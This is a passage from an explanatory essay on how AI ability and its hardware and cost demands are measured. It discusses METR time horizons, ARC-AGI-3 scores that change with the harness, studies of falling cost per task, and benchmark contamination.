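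The same list gives a recent example of how FLOP/s can mislead. Epoch AI now also rates chips by their memory and the links between them. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Measuring what they can do

A common measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, which METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, describes in a review of such measures. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks. A model's time horizon is how long these people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

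A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction two months later lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly every task in the test, its time horizon can't be measured. Britain's AI Security Institute, which METR quotes, has the same problem. Unless the institute limits how many tokens a model may use, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

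A model with a horizon of 16 hours fails half its attempts at tasks that take a person that long, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for two working days. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row and nobody checks the work in between, the model finishes about one project in a thousand.

The argument over whether AI has reached human level intensified with the launch of GPT-6 Astra, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, disputed this within days. Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in its best conditions, used fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels.

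ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. When ARC Prize launched the test, it also said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

More recently, in November 2026, Epoch AI reported a test of six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, even though those two lead its index of combined benchmark scores. The test covered only one employer's work and standard, and some people also fail to meet their employers' standards. Still, doing a job is closer to this report's definition of human-level AI than playing puzzle games is.

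### The same network with different software

Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied greatly with its harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it can remember. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its models. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows four of these levels, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

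| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The network was the same throughout. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model had used the Standard harness.

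OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why that harness held GPT-5.6 Sol back. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a method that raises its scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show the same effect.

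These results expose a gap in the resource check. An engineer who knows Astra's parameters can calculate the resources it needs per token, but a task's total demand is that figure times the number of tokens, which depends on the harness. At 740 tokens a second, the calculated limit for Mistral Large 4 on eight chips, a task of a million tokens takes 23 minutes, while a harness that needs a sixth as many tokens reduces this to 4 minutes. The harness is part of the architecture because it determines what the system stores and which parts exchange data. The same network with a different harness is therefore a different design, so someone who knows only the network doesn't know the whole design.

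Even a complete specification of a system doesn't determine how many steps it will take, because the system can keep trying. Kapoor and colleagues, whom METR quotes, give the example of AlphaCode, a programming system that solved almost no problems on its first attempt but over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Each attempt takes the same amount of computation, so one can correctly calculate the computation for a single attempt and still not know whether the design needs one attempt or a million.

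More effort per step can help too. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes a coding task that a model, given only the original bug report, solved 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% of the time at high effort. With clearer instructions, it succeeded 99.6% of the time, averaged over effort levels. So the number of steps a task needs also depends on how well the user describes it.

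For this reason, METR treats a score as a curve that rises with spending. It usually depicts AI scores as rising quickly and then levelling off, and human scores as rising more slowly but for longer. On such a task, a model might do better than a person when each has a budget of $100, but worse when each has $10,000. METR defines the model's expenditure horizon as the largest budget at which it still keeps up with people. Whether a design counts as human-level then depends partly on how much work one asks for.

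A poor result is therefore weak evidence that a network can't do something, just as one slow video decoder is weak evidence that a processor can't decode video quickly. For example, Astra failed in the Standard harness at games that the same network could win.

### What a finished task costs

The cost of a task shows how much hardware an ability needs in practice, although prices also include profit and discounts. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks by multiplying the tokens used by the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. That cost fell about 5-fold a year on difficult science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for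 a set of programming problems was also about 5-fold, but it rests on only 13 data points, and the true figure could be anything from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall a year.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year over the same period. This can happen even while prices fall. If prices fall 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many calculations, setting a new record costs ten times as much as before. On the science questions, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending.

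Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compares 21,024 posted prices with a scale of ability built from thousands of benchmark scores and finds a much slower decline. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given level of ability fell about 40% a year (95% interval about 10% to 59%), compared with 80% a year for Gundlach and colleagues' 5-fold fall.

The two studies measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu looks at models across the market, including overpriced ones. Zhu also covers a later period that only partly overlaps with theirs. Zhu's main figure is a price per token, so it doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs.

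Zhu could not establish that the cost per finished task declined. Three estimates, covering different months, range from a 38% fall to more than a doubling, and each has an uncertainty range that includes both a rise and a fall. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. Zhu also withdrew a per-task result from the paper's first version for lack of support. These findings don't refute estimates of a faster decline. In an Epoch AI study, Emberson and Roodman estimated that cost per task fell 13-fold a year, and Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in that study.

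A low price per attempt can also mislead if a model often fails. METR describes correcting for this by dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. On the coding task with the original bug report, low effort would be better value only if an attempt cost less than 47% as much as one at high effort, and only if someone could check the answers cheaply. Redwood Research instead asks how long a task can be while a model still has at least a 50% chance of completing it for a set fraction of what a person would cost, from 1/4 down to 1/32. If a model completes 60% of tasks of a given length, but only 70% of those within the budget, its success rate within the budget is 42%, which is below the 50% threshold.

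ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses, so the $17,332 it spent on Astra's maximum-effort run in the adapter would have paid for about 1,350 human attempts. The electricity a person's brain uses during a game, at 20 watts, costs less than a tenth of a cent. That electricity cost is some evidence of what physics allows, but an employer has to pay the person's wages.

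The amount of computation a model needs when it first gains an ability is therefore a poor guide to how much that ability will need later. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of running reasoning models will be a lasting burden because developers pay it with every use, unlike the cost of training. Epoch AI replies that the burden might not last, because the cost of reaching any given ability falls so quickly.

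### Would a working system settle the question?

A system that did people's intellectual work at a useful speed would prove claim B for its hardware, even if nobody knew why it worked. This is the strongest case for measurement. It avoids Loosemore's objection, because a finished system has no missing mechanism for an engineer to overlook, and it doesn't depend on any view of which details of the brain matter.

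It is hard to know whether the system really does the work. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with answers that a computer can check, and some of their questions may have been in the models' training text. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that the study's scale of ability depends on, and six behaved differently for newer models in a way consistent with such leaks. Removing those six left the ranking of the models almost unchanged (correlation 0.998) but changed the distances between them enough to cut some estimates of the price decline by more than half. Benchmarks can therefore rank models consistently and still give little idea of how far the best one is from human level.

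"Human level" can also mean different things within a single test. ARC Prize says that people can solve all of its games, meaning that at least one person solved each game. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with the better settings, which is not far below the average tester but far short of solving every game.

A test of one ability is weaker evidence about a network's other abilities than about a person's. Defenders of measurement can point out that employers hire people after a few exams and an interview, without a theory of intelligence, and that this mostly works. But employers have long experience of how abilities go together in people. Someone who can explain a legal argument, for example, can nearly always count the pages it is written on. Networks don't have to follow the human pattern. METR notes that if a model's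 time horizon were the same across different kinds of task, one could predict how it would do on a new kind without testing it. People can study whether horizons are that stable, and so how networks' abilities go together, by testing models on more kinds of work. Until they have a good answer, someone who wants to know whether a model can do a particular job has to test it on that job, as Epoch AI did.
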